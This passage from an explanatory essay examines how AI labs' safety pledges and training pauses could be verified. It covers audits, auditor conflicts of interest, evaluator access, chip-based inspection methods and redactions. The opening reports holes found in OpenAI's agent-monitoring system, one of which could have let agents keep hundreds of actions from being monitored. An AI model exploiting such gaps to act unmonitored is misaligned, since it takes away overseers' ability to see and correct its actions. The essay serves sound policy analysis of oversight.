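In an earlier pilot, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher into OpenAI for three weeks in July and August. They found several holes in the system that monitors OpenAI's AI agents, one of which could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that OpenAI says it has patched every hole that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this. An unverified fix could also weaken a pledge, so if an inspector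 finds that a pause is incomplete and the company says it has fixed the problem, somebody has to check the fix.

### Audit laws and the White House accord

A legal duty to have an audit would be worth more than a voluntary invitation, which a company can withdraw. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028. A yearly audit suits rules that change slowly, such as record-keeping requirements, but it is a poor way to catch a threshold crossing when a developer can train three models in four months. An auditor who arrives in December could still establish that the company crossed a threshold in March and said nothing, which would help deter lying if the penalty were large enough. The auditor's ability to establish this depends on whether they examine the models or only compare the company's paperwork with its framework.

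California's public registry of auditors can help expose those with no expertise or a bad record. It doesn't remove the conflict of interest if developers pick their auditor from the list and pay for the audit.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, tested how much that conflict matters. In Gujarat, India, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and their factories cut their pollution. AI is harder to measure than pollution, which probably makes it even easier for an auditor to favour the client. Illinois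 and California could adopt all three changes.

In the White House accord of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI made a weaker pledge, to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders can see and publish. It may even have weakened Altman's better promise of employee-level access. OpenAI didn't mention that promise when it presented its four November agreements as meeting its commitments under the accord.

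| Check | Who picks the checker | What the checker sees | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required review of Anthropic's Risk Reports | Anthropic, after consulting its board and Trust | The nearly complete report | Public criticism; Anthropic's leaders still decide |
| METR inside Anthropic | Anthropic | Roughly what its risk teams see | METR can publish; Anthropic needn't stop |
| OpenAI's four evaluators | OpenAI | Material for each agreed project | Partial publication; OpenAI decides on fixes |
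| White House accord | Each company | Largely up to the company | Voluntary, so no fine or forced halt |

In every row, the developer picks the checker and may carry on after a bad finding. The checks can embarrass a company, which raises F a little, but the company stays in the right-hand column of the earlier table, where detection alone can't protect the most valuable models. thezvi raises the same doubt about Amodei's proposed law on independently audited risk reports. He supports the proposal but asks who would decide whether a report was good enough, and thinks a reluctant company could easily game it.

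### Checking a pause between rivals

When rivals agree to pause together, each has to be sure that the others have stopped. Two American companies could use an evaluator they both trust. METR already works inside Anthropic and OpenAI, so in principle it could confirm to each company that the other had stopped training, and reveal nothing else. However, its current agreement with OpenAI is too narrow for that.

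Most research on verifying agreements between states starts with hardware, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips that only a few firms can make. The data centres that house these chips also use a lot of electricity. A hundred thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, with their servers and cooling, need about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city.

Inspectors would begin with a list of chips. Manufacturers could report every sale, and inspectors could visit data centres and compare serial numbers with the list. Other countries could look for a country's undeclared sites using satellite images, customs records and estimates of electricity use, all of which they can gather without the country's permission. In *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (2024), Akash Wasil, Tom Reed and colleagues sort the options partly by how much cooperation each needs.

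Electricity use shows whether chips are busy but not what they are doing. A power meter would be nearly enough to verify a pause that required everyone to switch their chips off. But companies will want to keep serving customers with their existing models, and a pause that allows this is harder to check, because a data centre serving customers looks much the same from outside as one training a new model.

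One way to distinguish training from answering customers is to monitor the traffic between chips. In a large pre-training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange data, while a small group can answer a customer's question without the rest. Devices on the network cables could measure that traffic, or limit it enough to make large runs impractical. This works less well for reinforcement learning, because the model spends much of its time generating attempts at a task, which is similar to generating answers for customers.

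Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed a more direct check. Each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model it was working on, a short code that changes if the model changes but doesn't reveal its contents. The developer would keep a log of its training. Inspectors would repeat short, randomly chosen parts of the log and see whether they got the same fingerprints. A fingerprint that matched nothing in the log would point to a secret training run.

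The inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a company secretly uses 1,000 of its 100,000 chips for a forbidden run. Each randomly chosen chip has a 1 percent chance of being part of the run, so the chance of missing the run after checking n chips is about 0.99 to the power n. Checking 230 chips gives a 90 percent chance of finding the run, and checking 300 gives a 95 percent chance. A 90 percent chance is enough to deter a developer in the example with G at 90, provided the developer would have to stop once caught.

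This works only if every chip is on the list. The main obstacle, which Anthropic's Clark and Favaro named, is that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. A silo takes a long time to build, stays in one place and can be recognized from space, whereas a training run takes months and happens in a building with many innocent uses. The run also produces a file that can be copied, so a country caught cheating can never prove that it has deleted every copy of the model, though it could seal a silo. It may therefore keep much of the gain, and the table shows how badly that weakens deterrence.

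Secret training runs become easier to hide each year as training methods improve. If the computing needed for a given ability fell to a third annually, a run that takes 27,000 chips today would take 1,000 in three years. Inspectors would then have to watch much smaller sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes monitoring any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. Many universities and ordinary businesses own that much. A limit this low might catch most secret runs, but enforcing it would require far more inspectors and be very intrusive.

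Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which concerns projects that use thousands of advanced chips. They think states could eventually use six largely independent methods. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. If the methods were fully independent and each had a 40 percent chance of catching a violation, together they would have a 95 percent chance. However, most of the technology doesn't exist yet or hasn't faced a determined attempt to defeat it, so an agreement signed in 2027 would have to depend mostly on inspections, intelligence and people willing to talk.

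### Trade secrets

AI companies object that anyone who can verify a pledge can also learn how to build their models. CNA reported that they worry about evaluators taking information to rivals. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, gave another reason in defending the redactions in METR's November study. In a post carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that publishing exactly what was speeding up Anthropic's research would hand others "a roadmap" for going faster and make the risks worse. Anthropic also called the details commercially sensitive, so this argument clearly serves its interests, but it is still a good argument because a safety check that showed every rival how to speed up could do more harm than the lie it was meant to catch.

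The usual remedy is to let a few people see the evidence and publish only their conclusions. In the OpenAI pilot, the researchers worked on site with an escort, using company devices that never left the building. This protects secrets fairly well, but everyone else has to trust the people who saw the evidence.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how redactions can keep outsiders from checking whether a threshold has been crossed. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the removal and say which conclusions depended on the missing evidence, but not what that evidence was. The philosopher Toby Ord argued that the public test scores were consistent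 with a speed-up factor of only about 1.4. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part Anthropic hadn't redacted. Both may be right, and nobody outside could settle whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, which is a factor of 2.

It would help if a second reader, such as a regulator or another evaluator, examined the full report and said whether the evidence supports METR's figure, without explaining how Anthropic got faster. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thezvi agrees. But each additional reader could leak the report, and a reader who works for one government won't reassure another government.

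Inspectors may be able to check whether a pause is being kept while learning almost nothing else. Shavit's fingerprints are designed for this. Researchers on nuclear disarmament have worked on devices with a similar purpose, which would measure a warhead and show only a green or red light, so that the inspector could confirm the warhead was real without learning its design. The host has to trust that such a device doesn't record more than it shows, and the inspector has to trust that the host hasn't rigged it to show green.

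A light like that could not show whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. METR needed about 15 interviews and 11 weeks of internal data to reach an estimate that ran from 1.3 to 3, and its view of what might slow Anthropic down changed several times. If a pledge's trigger requires that kind of judgement, inspectors will need to learn a lot, so the developer will have more reason to resist them. Negotiators who want a joint pause might do better with a trigger that a machine can check, such as a limit on computing power.
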